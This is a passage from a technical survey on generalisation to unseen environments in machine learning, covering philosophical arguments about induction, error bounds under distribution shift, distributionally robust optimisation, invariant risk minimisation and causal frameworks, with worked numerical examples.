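The counting argument has the same weakness as Wolpert's. It gives equal weight to every series of environments, including those whose environments have nothing in common. Without equal weights, the argument shows only that, for any way of inferring a restriction from past environments, some possible next environment violates that restriction. This does not imply that all restrictions are equally credible.

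Some philosophers defend a local view of induction, on which different inductions rest on different assumptions. Elliott Sober argued that Hume was wrong to infer, from the fact that every induction needs some assumption, that there is one assumption, the uniformity of nature, that every induction needs. The developer of a wildlife classifier does not have to defend the uniformity of nature, only the claim that moving a camera to a beach does not change whether an animal is a cow or a camel. There is plenty of evidence for this besides the training photographs. In practice, restrictions on the set of unseen environments usually come from such background knowledge.

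Sober accepted that the evidence for a local assumption rests on further assumptions, so an endless regress replaces Hume's circular argument. Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling, because each step involves a limited claim rather than one enormous untestable one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that this resolves the problem. They observe that the regress soon goes beyond machine learning, because people seldom arrived at a model's assumptions by running a learning algorithm. Hume's original problem remains, but it is no worse for learning machines than for people. For a developer, the practical question is whether a restriction has independent support or is supported only by the fact that the training environments happened to satisfy it.

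Ebtekar and colleagues build background knowledge into Solomonoff's method. Their ideal predictor favours short programs that can use all the information already available, such as the contents of the internet. Up to a constant, another predictor can have a lower total loss on some data only to the extent that its code contains information about those data that was not already available. This is an attractive account of using everything one knows, but the ideal predictor is incomputable, and the guarantee limits its loss only relative to other predictors, not its error in a new environment. If the available information does not determine how the client classifies yaks, the ideal predictor may also misclassify them.

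### Meta-induction

Hans Reichenbach tried to avoid the regress by defending a weaker claim. He argued that we might be able to show that induction will succeed if any method does, even if we can't show that it will succeed. Gerhard Schurz's *meta-induction* develops this idea by applying induction to methods of prediction. A meta-inductive predictor tracks the success of the methods available to it and gives more weight to those that have done well.

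Results on online learning support part of this. Suppose the pool contains 1,024 methods with equal initial weights, and the predictor uses the weighted average described earlier. By the bound Sterkenburg proves, the predictor's total loss never exceeds that of the best method in the pool by more than 10 bits, however long the sequence is. The bound holds for every sequence, including one an opponent designs to make the predictor do badly, so it doesn't assume that nature is uniform. Schurz concludes that results of this kind solve Hume's problem.

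Wolpert disagrees. A meta-inductive predictor, like any other method, has a 1/2 chance of error on the next symbol when averaged evenly over all sequences. He explains that this is compatible with the online-learning results because they compare methods on the same sequence, and such comparisons can favour one method even if all have the same average error. He argues that, under standard Bayesian decision theory, such an advantage is no reason to prefer a method. He adds that scientists compare only a few theories and seldom switch between them, whereas the guarantees apply to a predictor that may change its choice after every observation.

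He also rejects the claim that some method is sure to succeed whenever any method does. Suppose cross-validation and anti-cross-validation each choose between two learners, one that gives every unseen input the more common label in the training set and one that gives it the less common label. The two methods always choose different learners, so their answers are always opposite and their error rates sum to 1. If all inputs have the same label, anti-cross-validation is wrong on every unseen input. Its error averages 1/2 over all labelling functions, so it must be below 1/2 for some other functions, and cross-validation's error is above 1/2 for those.

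Wolpert's appeal to the even average does not affect the bound, and it is open to the objection that this average assumes learning to be impossible. The bound is still of little use for unseen environments, because it guarantees only performance close to that of the best method in the pool, and the methods may all be bad. It also requires the correct answer after every prediction. If a new hospital supplies no labels, the methods' only records come from earlier hospitals, and relying on those records assumes that the methods that did best there will also do best at the new one.

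## Limiting how far the test distribution can move

One way to recover a bound is to assume that the test distribution $Q$ lies within some radius of the training distribution $P$. The admissible set is then a ball centred on $P$. The choice of distance measure affects both the strength of the guarantee and the kinds of change it covers.

### From training error to test error

Let $P$ and $Q$ be joint distributions over inputs and labels, so that a change in the labels also counts as a shift in distribution. Let $A$ be the set of labelled examples that a predictor $f$ gets wrong. Under 0-1 loss, the error rates of $f$ are $R^P(f) = P(A)$ and $R^Q(f) = Q(A)$. Since the error rate is the probability of an event, it can't change much between $P$ and $Q$ if no event's probability can.

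The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_S |P(S) - Q(S)|.$$

Since $A$ is one such event,

$$R^Q(f) \le R^P(f) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If the training error is 2% and the distance is at most 0.05, the test error is at most 7%. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) relates this distance to contaminated data. If 5% of the test examples come from an arbitrary source and the rest from $P$, the distance is at most 0.05. That source may reverse every label, so the bound has to add the full five percentage points.

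A second option is to limit the density ratio, by assuming that no event becomes more than $B$ times as likely in the test as in training. Then

$$R^Q(f) \le B \, R^P(f).$$

With a training error of 2%, $B = 10$ gives at most 20%, and $B = 50$ gives 100%, which is no guarantee.

This bound is exact. The test risk reaches it when the probability of every example in $A$ is multiplied by $B$ and the probability of everything else is scaled down in proportion. For $B = 10$, the errors go from 2% of the examples to 20%. For $B = 50$, the test consists entirely of errors, as in the environment that repeats a predictor's mistakes. For any predictor with some training error, the worst-case risk is 1 once $B$ is as large as $1/R^P(f)$, so if nothing limits $B$, the worst-case risk is 1 again.

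An ordinary change can have the same effect. Suppose that half of the training photographs show cows, 90% of them on grass and 10% on sand, and that every camel is on sand. Cows on sand make up 5% of all photographs, so a predictor that mislabels 40% of these and nothing else has a training error of 2%. If half of the test photographs also show cows, but all of them on sand, this kind of photograph becomes ten times as common and the test error is 20%.

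The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* limits an average instead of a maximum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\ln \frac{q(X,Y)}{p(X,Y)}\right].$$

Some examples may become very much more likely, provided that the average logarithm of the ratio over the test examples stays low. The unit is the nat. To give an idea of the scale, if the test contains only one kind of photograph, and that kind made up 37% of the training data, the divergence is 1 nat. For a predictor with training error $p$, the nearest distribution that gives a test error of $t$ is at a divergence of

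$$t \ln\frac{t}{p} + (1-t)\ln\frac{1-t}{1-p}.$$

If $p = 0.02$, this reaches 1 nat when $t$ is about 0.43. The divergence is not symmetric, so a limit of 1 nat on $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ instead allows a test error of about 67%.

| Limit on the test distribution | Highest test error, from 2% in training |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance 0.05 | 7% |
| Density ratio 10 | 20% |
| Density ratio 50 | 100% |
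| $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ of 1 nat | 43% |
| $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ of 1 nat | 67% |

These figures assume that the training risk is known exactly. If it is estimated from 10,000 photographs, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of about 1.2 percentage points. A density ratio of 10 multiplies this margin too, so the upper bound on the test risk is 32% instead of 20%.

### Small changes to each input

Limits on the density ratio or on $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ rule out new kinds of input. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) explains that a ball defined by such a limit contains no distribution that gives positive probability to anything with zero probability under $P$. If the training source never produces a cow in snow, a test distribution in which one photograph in a million shows one is outside the ball, whatever its radius.

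The *Wasserstein distance* accounts for how similar inputs are to each other. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand. The work of moving sand is its amount times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. If every training photograph is made slightly brighter, the new distribution is close to the original by this measure, even if none of the brighter photographs could have occurred in training.

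The main application in machine learning is to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a predictor fail, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers usually assume that the attacker can move each input by at most some $\varepsilon$. Arjovsky points out that this puts the test distribution in a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and considers the assumption realistic here and useful for training methods. However, the ball restricts only the average movement, so it also contains test distributions that exceed the attacker's limit, such as one in which 99% of the inputs stay where they are and 1% move by $100\varepsilon$.

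If the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance, the test risk is at most the training risk plus $L$ times the Wasserstein distance. Right-or-wrong scoring has no such $L$, because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 where the predictor's answer changes. A bound is still possible if the predictor's mistakes are far from most training inputs. Suppose that every input keeps its label as it moves, and let $m(\rho)$ be the share of training examples that a move of at most $\rho$ could turn into errors. A test error must then come either from one of these examples or from one that moved further than $\rho$. If the average movement is at most $w$, at most a share $w/\rho$ can have moved that far, so

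$$R^Q(f) \le m(\rho) + \frac{w}{\rho}.$$

With $m(0.2) = 4\%$ and $w = 0.01$, the test error is at most 9%. The training error does not appear in this bound. A predictor can be right on every training photograph and still have $m(\rho)$ close to 1 if tiny changes to the photographs are enough to make it wrong.

### A distance that depends on the hypothesis class

Even with plenty of unlabelled test inputs, a developer can't in general estimate the total variation distance. Two samples of photographs will have no photograph in common whether they come from the same distribution or from very different ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, avoid the problem by considering only differences that matter to rules in the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$. The later version of their bound, in *A theory of learning from different domains*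 (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), uses the distance

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = \sup_{g,h \in \mathcal{H}} \big| \Pr_P[g(X) \neq h(X)] - \Pr_Q[g(X) \neq h(X)] \big|,$$

which is the most that the rate of disagreement between any two rules can change. For every rule $f$ in the class,

$$R^Q(f) \le R^P(f) + d_{\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left[ R^P(h) + R^Q(h) \right].$$

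To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule with the lowest joint error $\lambda$. Whenever $f$ is wrong on a test example, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so $R^Q(f)$ is at most $R^Q(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement under $Q$. That rate is at most $d_{\mathcal{H}}(P,Q)$ higher than their rate of disagreement under $P$. The rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement under $P$ is at most $R^P(f) + R^P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

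Estimating the first term requires only labelled training data, and estimating the second requires only unlabelled inputs from both environments, though possibly many of them. With a VC dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, the theorem's margin for sampling error is about 57 percentage points for 10,000 inputs from each environment, and about 7 for a million. The third term includes the error of $h^*$ in the test environment, so estimating it requires test labels.

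A simpler relative of $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ is easier to compute. Train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and convert its error rate into a distance between 0 (it can only guess) and 2 (it is always right). Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues did this for a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and tested on abstracts of biomedical papers. They compared three ways of representing the words:

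| Representation | Training loss | Distance (maximum 2) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations of features | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Features matched across the two sources | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The 2006 version of the bound adds this distance in full, so for the original features it exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee, even though the program got about three words in four right. The theory was more useful for choosing a representation. Random combinations of features made the two sources look alike but lost information needed for the task. The matched features kept both the distance and the training loss low, and had the lowest test error.

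The theory depends on $\lambda$ being small. The 2006 paper acknowledges that one can construct labels that some rule in the class fits perfectly in training but no rule in the class fits at test time. It argues that this does not happen in realistic problems if the class is rich enough. A richer class may prevent this, but it also contains more pairs of rules, which can increase $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ but never reduce it. If the class contains every possible rule, $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ becomes the total variation distance between the input distributions, which the developer cannot estimate. In the example of alternating points, $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ is at most $1/n$ but $\lambda$ is $1 - 1/n$. The impossibility theorems of Ben-David and colleagues show that both must be small.

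### Training against the worst case

Instead of training a predictor first and bounding its test error afterwards, a developer can search for the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk in the ball:

$$\min_f \; \sup_{Q \,:\, D(Q,P) \le r} R^Q(f),$$

where $D$ is the chosen distance and $r$ the radius. This is *distributionally robust optimisation*. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand.

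If the density ratio is at most $B$, the worst-case risk is the average loss over the $1/B$ of training examples with the highest loss. Suppose one predictor has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of examples and 1 on the rest, while another has a loss of 0.25 on all of them. The first has the lower average loss, 0.19. But for $B = 10$, the worst-case risk is the average over only the worst tenth of examples, which is 1 for the first predictor and 0.25 for the second, so robust training selects the second.

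With right-or-wrong scoring, this advantage disappears. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) consider balls based on $f$-divergences, a family of distances that depend only on the density ratio and include the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They prove that the worst-case risk in such a ball ranks predictors exactly as the training risk does, until the worst-case risk reaches 1. This is because every error has the same loss, so the worst case depends on the predictor only through its training error. At $B = 10$, a predictor with a training error of 2% has a worst-case risk of 20% and one with 3% has 30%, so robust training would select the same predictor as ordinary training.

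In the earlier photographs, 90% of the cows are on grass and every camel is on sand. The green rule has a training error of 5%. Suppose the shape rule has an error of 6%, because tall grass or dust sometimes hides the outline. If all the cows move to the sand, the green rule's error rises to 50% and the shape rule's stays at about 6%. Yet robust training selects the green rule at every value of $B$ below 20, and from 20 upwards both rules have a worst-case risk of 1. Arjovsky attributes the problem to the width of the ball, which lets the probability of any example rise, so robust training treats mistakes on sand the same as mistakes anywhere else.

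Developers train classifiers with a continuous loss and count errors only afterwards. Hu and colleagues show that using such a loss does not generally solve the problem. With unlimited data and no restriction on the predictor, at least one solution of robust training makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With a finite sample and two labels, robust training is equivalent to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

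Wasserstein balls are more useful here because they account for distances between inputs. For logistic regression, a standard classification method, Kuhn and colleagues report that the worst-case loss is the average training loss plus the radius times the steepest rate at which the loss can change. Suppose one predictor has an average loss of 0.10 and a steepest rate of 2, and another has 0.12 and 0.5. At a radius of 0.01, the first has the lower worst-case loss (0.12 against 0.125), but at 0.05 the second does (0.145 against 0.20). The developer's choice of radius therefore determines which predictor training produces.

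### Choosing the radius

If the radius is too small, $Q$ lies outside the ball and the guarantee does not apply, while too large a radius makes the predictor too conservative. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes for Wasserstein balls. At radius 0, robust training is the same as ordinary training. Once the radius is as large as the greatest distance between two possible inputs, the ball contains every distribution that puts all its probability on a single input, and the limit has no effect. In an investment example from Kuhn and colleagues, as the radius grows, it eventually becomes optimal to divide money equally among all available assets, regardless of their past performance.

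Much of the theory offers a formula for the radius, but usually to cover the distance between a finite sample and the distribution $P$ that produced it. This distance shrinks as the sample grows, but according to *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025), it shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ examples when the number of coordinates $d$ is large. With 20 coordinates, halving the distance takes about a million times as much data. The paper uses knowledge of which variables cause which to get a tighter set. Either way, the radius covers only sampling error. A hospital with unlimited records of its own patients would get a radius of 0, even if the patients at the next hospital were very different.

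Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, make the same criticism of most earlier guarantees, and bound the loss under the test distribution itself. One term in their bound is proportional to the distance from $Q$ to the nearest distribution in the ball, so it falls as the radius grows and vanishes once the ball contains $Q$. Another term, a penalty for caution, rises with the radius. Choosing a radius that balances the two requires outside information about the shift. If the shift's size is known but not its direction, the size can serve as the radius. If the direction is known but people have badly underestimated the size, Li and colleagues find that robust satisficing, a rival method with no radius, can do better. The user sets an acceptable average loss, and the method makes any excess over it grow as slowly as possible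 with the distance between $Q$ and $P$.

Other recent work sets the radius from data. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a high quantile of its own forecast errors and uses this as the radius. At the 90% quantile, training penalises a radius that is too small nine times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount. A separate penalty on size keeps the radius from growing unnecessarily. This is sensible for daily forecasts, where past errors already reflect some of the ways conditions change, but those errors will not reflect a kind of change that has not happened before.

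*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses the radius by checking how often the worst-case figure covers the average loss on held-out batches of data. The test problem is buying stock when each unit costs 1, each unit of unmet demand costs 20, and demand is between 0 and 1. At a radius of 1, the ball contains every distribution of demand, and the best decision is to buy the maximum. The worst-case figure then covers every batch, but the cost is 1 each time, even if demand is always 0.3 and an order of 0.3 would have been enough. High coverage alone therefore doesn't show that a radius is good. The paper also warns that covering the average of a batch is not the same as covering the true mean, or as having the whole distribution inside the ball. If the batches come from the training environment, they contain no information about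 how far away a new environment may be.

Labelled examples from the new environment would be more informative, but with enough of them the developer would not need a radius at all.

### Large changes that people handle easily

Many everyday changes move the test distribution well outside any Wasserstein ball small enough to be useful. Arjovsky notes that beaches and pastures are far apart pixel by pixel, so moving the cows to the beach is one such change. Limiting density ratios does not help much either, since they are large when cows on sand are rare in training and infinite when there are none.

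A larger radius would include such changes, but also many others. In Arjovsky's Gaussian example, the label is $X_1$ plus noise and the second input is $\beta$ times the label plus noise. When $\beta$ goes from 10 to −200, the typical size of the second input goes from about 14 to about 283, and the Wasserstein distance between the two environments is more than 200. A ball around the first environment that is large enough to contain the second also contains one in which every label is 200 higher and nothing else has changed. In that environment, the predictor that outputs $X_1$ has a mean squared error of 40,001, although its error is 1 for every value of $\beta$. This predictor is safe when $\beta$ changes because the relation between $X_1$ and the label stays the same however far the second input moves, but a limit on distance does not keep that relation fixed.

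## Assuming that some relations stay the same

A developer can assume that some relation between inputs and labels is the same in every admissible environment, instead of limiting how far environments can be from the training data. This assumption is called *invariance*. Environments can then differ without limit in other respects, and some predictor may still have a finite worst-case risk across the admissible set.

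Arjovsky's Gaussian example is a simple case, and the errors of 0.01 and 865 given earlier follow from its three equations,

$$X_1 = N_0, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_1, \qquad X_2 = \beta Y + N_2,$$

where $N_0$, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent standard normal variables and only $\beta$ differs between environments. If $\beta = b$ in training, the inputs provide two measurements of the label. $X_1$ measures it with a noise variance of 1, and $X_2/b$ measures it with a noise variance of $1/b^2$. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its variance gives the predictor with the lowest squared error,

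$$f_b(X) = \frac{X_1 + bX_2}{1 + b^2}.$$

To find its error in an environment with a different $\beta$, substitute the equations for $X_2$ and $Y$:

$$Y - f_b(X) = \frac{b(b-\beta)\,N_0 + \big(1 + b(b-\beta)\big)N_1 - bN_2}{1+b^2}.$$

The noise terms are independent with variance 1, so the mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients. For $\beta = b = 10$ this is $(1 + 100)/101^2$, or about 0.01. For $b = 10$ and $\beta = -200$ it is

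$$\frac{2100^2 + 2101^2 + 10^2}{101^2} = \frac{8{,}824{,}301}{10{,}201} \approx 865.$$

The predictor that outputs $X_1$ is always off by $N_1$, so its error is 1 in every environment. If $\beta$ can be 0, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk, because when $\beta = 0$, $X_2$ is pure noise and the inputs contain no information about $N_1$. The error of any linear predictor that gives $X_2$ some weight grows without limit as $\beta$ moves away from zero.

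Arjovsky supposes that the learner has data from two environments, with $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$. Ordinary least squares on equal amounts of data from each gives roughly $0.18X_1 + 0.054X_2$. Its errors are 0.29 and 0.08 in the training environments, much lower than 1, but 277 at $\beta = -200$. Minimising the larger of the two training risks does not solve the problem, because Arjovsky proves that, under mild conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, and with positive values of $\beta$ any such average gives $X_2$ a positive weight. He describes this as interpolating between the training environments when the task requires extrapolating beyond them.

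The least-squares predictor, which uses $X_2$, has an error below 1 whenever $\beta$ is between about 4 and 29. A developer who was sure that $\beta$ would stay in that range should therefore prefer it to $X_1$.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The two training environments do contain a hint that $X_2$ is unreliable. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of 1 in both, while a regression on $X_2$ alone gives 0.100 in one and 0.050 in the other. *Invariant risk minimisation*, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, builds a training method on this hint. The learner looks for a representation $\Phi$, a function that extracts features from the input, together with a classifier $w$ that turns those features into an answer. The same $w$ must be the best possible classifier for those features in every training environment. Among the pairs that meet this condition, the learner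 picks the one with the lowest average risk:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{v} R^e(v \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e,$$

where $E$ is the number of training environments. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so in practice developers replace the condition with a penalty. The penalty is the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to $w$, which is zero when $w$ is optimal there.

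According to Liu and colleagues, such methods assume that some features of the input have the same relation to the label in all admissible environments and are sufficient to predict the label up to independent noise. Under this assumption, they prove that predicting the average label given those features minimises the worst-case risk.

The assumption covers all admissible environments, but a learner can check for stability only in the training ones. Liu and colleagues give an example of a relation that is stable in training but not in every admissible environment. A classifier must tell cats from dogs in photographs that also show a background (water or grass) and a photographer's signature (Irma or Eric). In both training environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. Irma signed 90% of the cat photographs in one environment and 10% in the other. A learner that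 compares the two environments can discard the signature but not the background, whose relation to the label is the same in both. Yet the admissible set includes environments where every cat is on grass and every dog is in water.

Each training environment in this example mixes two others with opposite backgrounds. If the learner could separate the two, it could detect that the background is unreliable. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a method that clusters pooled data into more varied environments. The method needs some images that break the usual pairing, such as cats on grass, so it could not help with the coloured digits, where colour and shape agree in every training image.

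In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) argues more generally that any guarantee for unseen environments must encode causal structure. His theorem assumes that a causal model governs all environments, and defines unreliable features as those whose relation to the label changes. It follows almost directly that a predictor should avoid them. The broader claim is too strong, since a limit on total variation distance gives a guarantee without any causal assumption. Fokoué also restates the result that invariant risk minimisation recovers the causal features if the training environments are diverse enough, though it is harder to determine how diverse they must be.

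### Too few training environments

In Arjovsky's example, two training environments are not enough. Consider a combination $\Phi = c_1X_1 + c_2X_2$. Its best weight in an environment is 1 if $\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y] = \mathbb{E}[\Phi^2]$, which works out as

$$c_1 + 2c_2\beta = c_1^2 + 2c_1c_2\beta + c_2^2(2\beta^2+1).$$

The predictor $X_1$ satisfies this for every $\beta$. But a second combination, approximately $-0.80X_1 + 0.06X_2$, also satisfies it for $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$. Its errors in these two environments are 1.60 and 0.40, which average exactly 1, the same as for $X_1$. Invariant risk minimisation therefore ranks the two equally, although the second has an error of about 358 at $\beta = -200$.

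With a third environment, no combination that uses $X_2$ can satisfy all the equations. If $c_2$ is not zero, subtracting the equations for two values $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ gives $c_1 + (\beta_1 + \beta_2)c_2 = 1$. Three different values of $\beta$ have three different pairwise sums, so this can't hold for every pair.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculate how many training environments invariant risk minimisation needs in a model of classification. The label is $+1$ or $-1$. Some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while another $d_e$ "environmental" features have averages that depend on both the label and the environment. The learner observes a mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from $E$ training environments. If the mixture is linear and $E > d_e$, then except in degenerate cases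 the method finds the best predictor that uses only the invariant features. If $E \le d_e$ and the environments' averages are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features also satisfies the method's invariance condition, and has a lower training risk than the invariant predictor. The method then selects the wrong predictor even with perfect optimisation.

Suppose there are two environmental features, each with a noise variance of 1, and the two labels are equally common. For the label $+1$, the features' averages are 3 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 3 in the second. For the label $-1$, the signs are reversed. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but in both, the sum of the two features has a variance of 2 and an average of 4 for the label $+1$. A classifier that uses the sign of the sum is wrong on 0.23% of inputs. If the best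 possible error rate using the invariant features is 5%, a learner that minimises average risk will use the sum. In a new environment where the averages for the label $+1$ are $-1$ and $-3$, the same classifier is wrong 99.8% of the time. A third training environment would have shown that the sum is unreliable, unless its averages also added up to 4.

More features allow more such combinations, but each additional environment removes only one degree of freedom. Photographs differ in many ways, such as background, light, season and lens, so a developer with data from ten places probably has far fewer environments than environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the favourable case "perhaps unlikely".

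### Test data far from the training data

Non-linear representations cause a different problem, because they can treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that extracts only the invariant features from inputs close to any of the training environments, and all the features from inputs elsewhere. The resulting predictor matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all training data. It differs on a share of at most

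$$p = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets how large a region counts as close. With 100 environmental features and $\epsilon = 2$, this is about four inputs in a million. The penalty is proportional to $p^2$ times a factor that depends on the features and the environments, so it is close to zero as well.

If the averages of the environmental features in a new environment are far enough from those in training, almost every input lies outside the familiar region. The predictor then uses the environmental features freely, much as one from ordinary training does. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if the relation between those features and the label is also reversed strongly enough, the predictor's error rate is above 97.5%, minus a small correction. In this model, a low penalty on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate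 in distant environments.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that a real network would learn it. A training procedure that favours simple functions might avoid a representation that switches at the edge of the training data. The guarantee would then depend on that preference, which is not part of the invariance assumption. Training environments that cover the whole space of possible environments would also prevent the failure, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that ordinary training would then do about as well.

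### When the causal relation is known to be stable

Perhaps the difficulty is only in finding the stable relation. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, study what remains impossible when the stable relation is causal and the training data reveal it completely for familiar inputs. In their model,

$$Y = f(X) + \xi,$$

where the *causal function* $f$ never changes. The noise $\xi$ may depend on a hidden variable that also affects $X$. Environments differ through *interventions*, which are changes in how $X$ arises that leave $f$ and the distribution of $\xi$ alone.

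The causal function has the same risk under every intervention, the variance of $\xi$, because $Y - f(X)$ is always $\xi$. If at least one admissible intervention breaks the link between $X$ and the hidden variable, for example by setting $X$ at random, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk. Without such an intervention, another predictor may do better by using that link. However, Christiansen and colleagues prove that a predictor chosen for one set of interventions can do worse than the causal function if the actual interventions fall outside that set. The least-squares predictor in Arjovsky's example has the same weakness when $\beta$ is outside the range from 4 to 29.

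To use the causal function in a new environment, the learner must know its values there. Suppose $X$ is the dose of a drug, $Y$ is a patient's response, and the training doses range from 0 to 10 milligrams. Even if the data determine $f$ exactly in this range, infinitely many continuous functions match it there but differ at 20 milligrams. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if $f$ may be any continuous function and interventions can reach outside the training support, no predictor is guaranteed to come close to the lowest possible worst-case risk. For any predictor and any number $c$, some model fits the training distribution perfectly but makes the predictor's worst-case risk exceed the lowest possible one by at least $c$. As with the missing yaks earlier, the training data don't cover the cases that matter, even though the relation between dose and response is the same for everyone.

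A limit on the slope of $f$ gives a partial guarantee. Suppose that $f$ never changes by more than $K$ per unit of $X$, that new inputs are at most a distance $\delta$ from the training support, and that every intervention breaks the link with the hidden variable. Then any predictor within the slope limit that matches $f$ on the training support has a worst-case risk within

$$4\delta^2K^2$$

of the lowest possible. If the response changes by at most 2 points per milligram, this allowance is 4 squared points for doses up to half a milligram outside the training range, and 1,600 for doses up to 10 milligrams outside it. The guarantee is therefore useful only near the training data.

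A stronger assumption about the form of $f$ removes the limit on distance. If $f$ is linear, or continues in a straight line outside the training support, its values on the support determine it everywhere. The learner can then generalise to inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, even when the test distribution lies outside any useful ball around $P$. This works only if $f$ does continue in a straight line beyond the training doses, and data from those doses provide no evidence that it does.

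Christiansen and colleagues also need to restrict the interventions. If an intervention can set $X$ to a multiple of the hidden variable, the problem can be unsolvable even when $f$ is linear and the training data determine its slope. In their example, the training distribution is compatible with many strengths of the hidden variable's effect on $Y$, and the best predictor under such an intervention depends on that strength.

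### Interventions on upstream variables

Sometimes an environment changes $X$ only indirectly, through an upstream variable $A$. Suppose altitude ($A$) affects temperature ($X$), which affects crop yield ($Y$). Sunshine, which nobody recorded, affects both temperature and yield. The equation for temperature is $X = g(A) + \text{noise}$, where $g$ gives the average temperature at each altitude. The new environments are farms at other altitudes.

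Christiansen and colleagues prove that generalisation is possible if three things hold:

- the training data determine $g$ at every altitude that may occur, including new ones;
- they determine $f$ at every temperature in the training support;
- either the new temperatures stay within that support, or the values of $f$ there determine it everywhere.

An impossibility result shows why the condition on $g$ matters. Suppose yield is known to be a linear function of temperature, but $g$ can be any continuous function. If all the training farms are below 1,000 metres and new ones may be at 3,000 metres, the data do not determine how cold the new farms will be. With a hidden variable like sunshine, no predictor is then guaranteed to come close to the lowest possible worst-case risk, and any predictor other than $f$ can be worse than the best one by an arbitrarily large amount. The causal function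 $f$ still has a constant risk, the variance of $\xi$, but the learner cannot work out whether another predictor would do much better, because that depends on the unknown temperatures.

### Limiting how much a feature's variation can grow

Exact invariance is rare in practice. A cow's outline looks slightly different in long grass, so a useful theory should allow a feature to vary slightly in training and somewhat more in unseen environments. Ye and colleagues do this with the *expansion function* $s$ in their definition of a learnable problem. An informative feature that varies by $v$ in training varies by at most $s(v)$ over all admissible environments, and $s(v)$ shrinks to 0 as $v$ does.

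Suppose that $s(v) = 3v$ and that a classifier uses a single feature. Ye and colleagues allow variation to be measured by total variation distance, separately for each label, and assume that all labels are equally common in every environment. If the feature's variation is 0.05 across the training environments, it is at most 0.15 across all environments. The classifier's error rate for each label can then rise by at most 15 percentage points, so a classifier with a 3% error rate in every training environment has an error rate of at most 18% in an unseen one.

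The assumption applies only to informative features, which have clearly different distributions for different labels in every training environment. Otherwise, an irrelevant detail could make a problem unlearnable. For example, a date stamp that is the same on all training photographs may change later, but a classifier gains nothing from using it.

In the cows and camels problem, 80% of cows are on grass in one training environment and 90% in the other, so the background has a variation of at least 0.1 in training. Its variation over all environments is 1, because every cow is on grass in some environments and none is in others. An expansion function allows this if it reaches 1 at or before 0.1. The theory then gives no guarantee for the green rule, but it gives a strong one for the shape rule because shape does not vary.

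Most classifiers combine several features, and checking each one separately is not enough. Two joint distributions can look the same in every single feature and still not overlap at all. Ye and colleagues therefore take the largest variation of any weighted sum of the features, with the weights scaled to length 1. Call this $V$. They bound the gap between the worst risk over all environments and the worst risk in training. If the final step of the classifier is linear, then for suitable bounded losses the gap is at most a constant times $s(V)$. For other classifiers, under conditions on the smoothness and tails of the feature distributions, it is at most a constant times

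$$s(V)^{\alpha^2/(\alpha+d)^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is larger for smoother distributions with thinner tails. With $\alpha = d = 10$ the exponent is 1/4, so reducing $s(V)$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the bound only by a factor of about 3.

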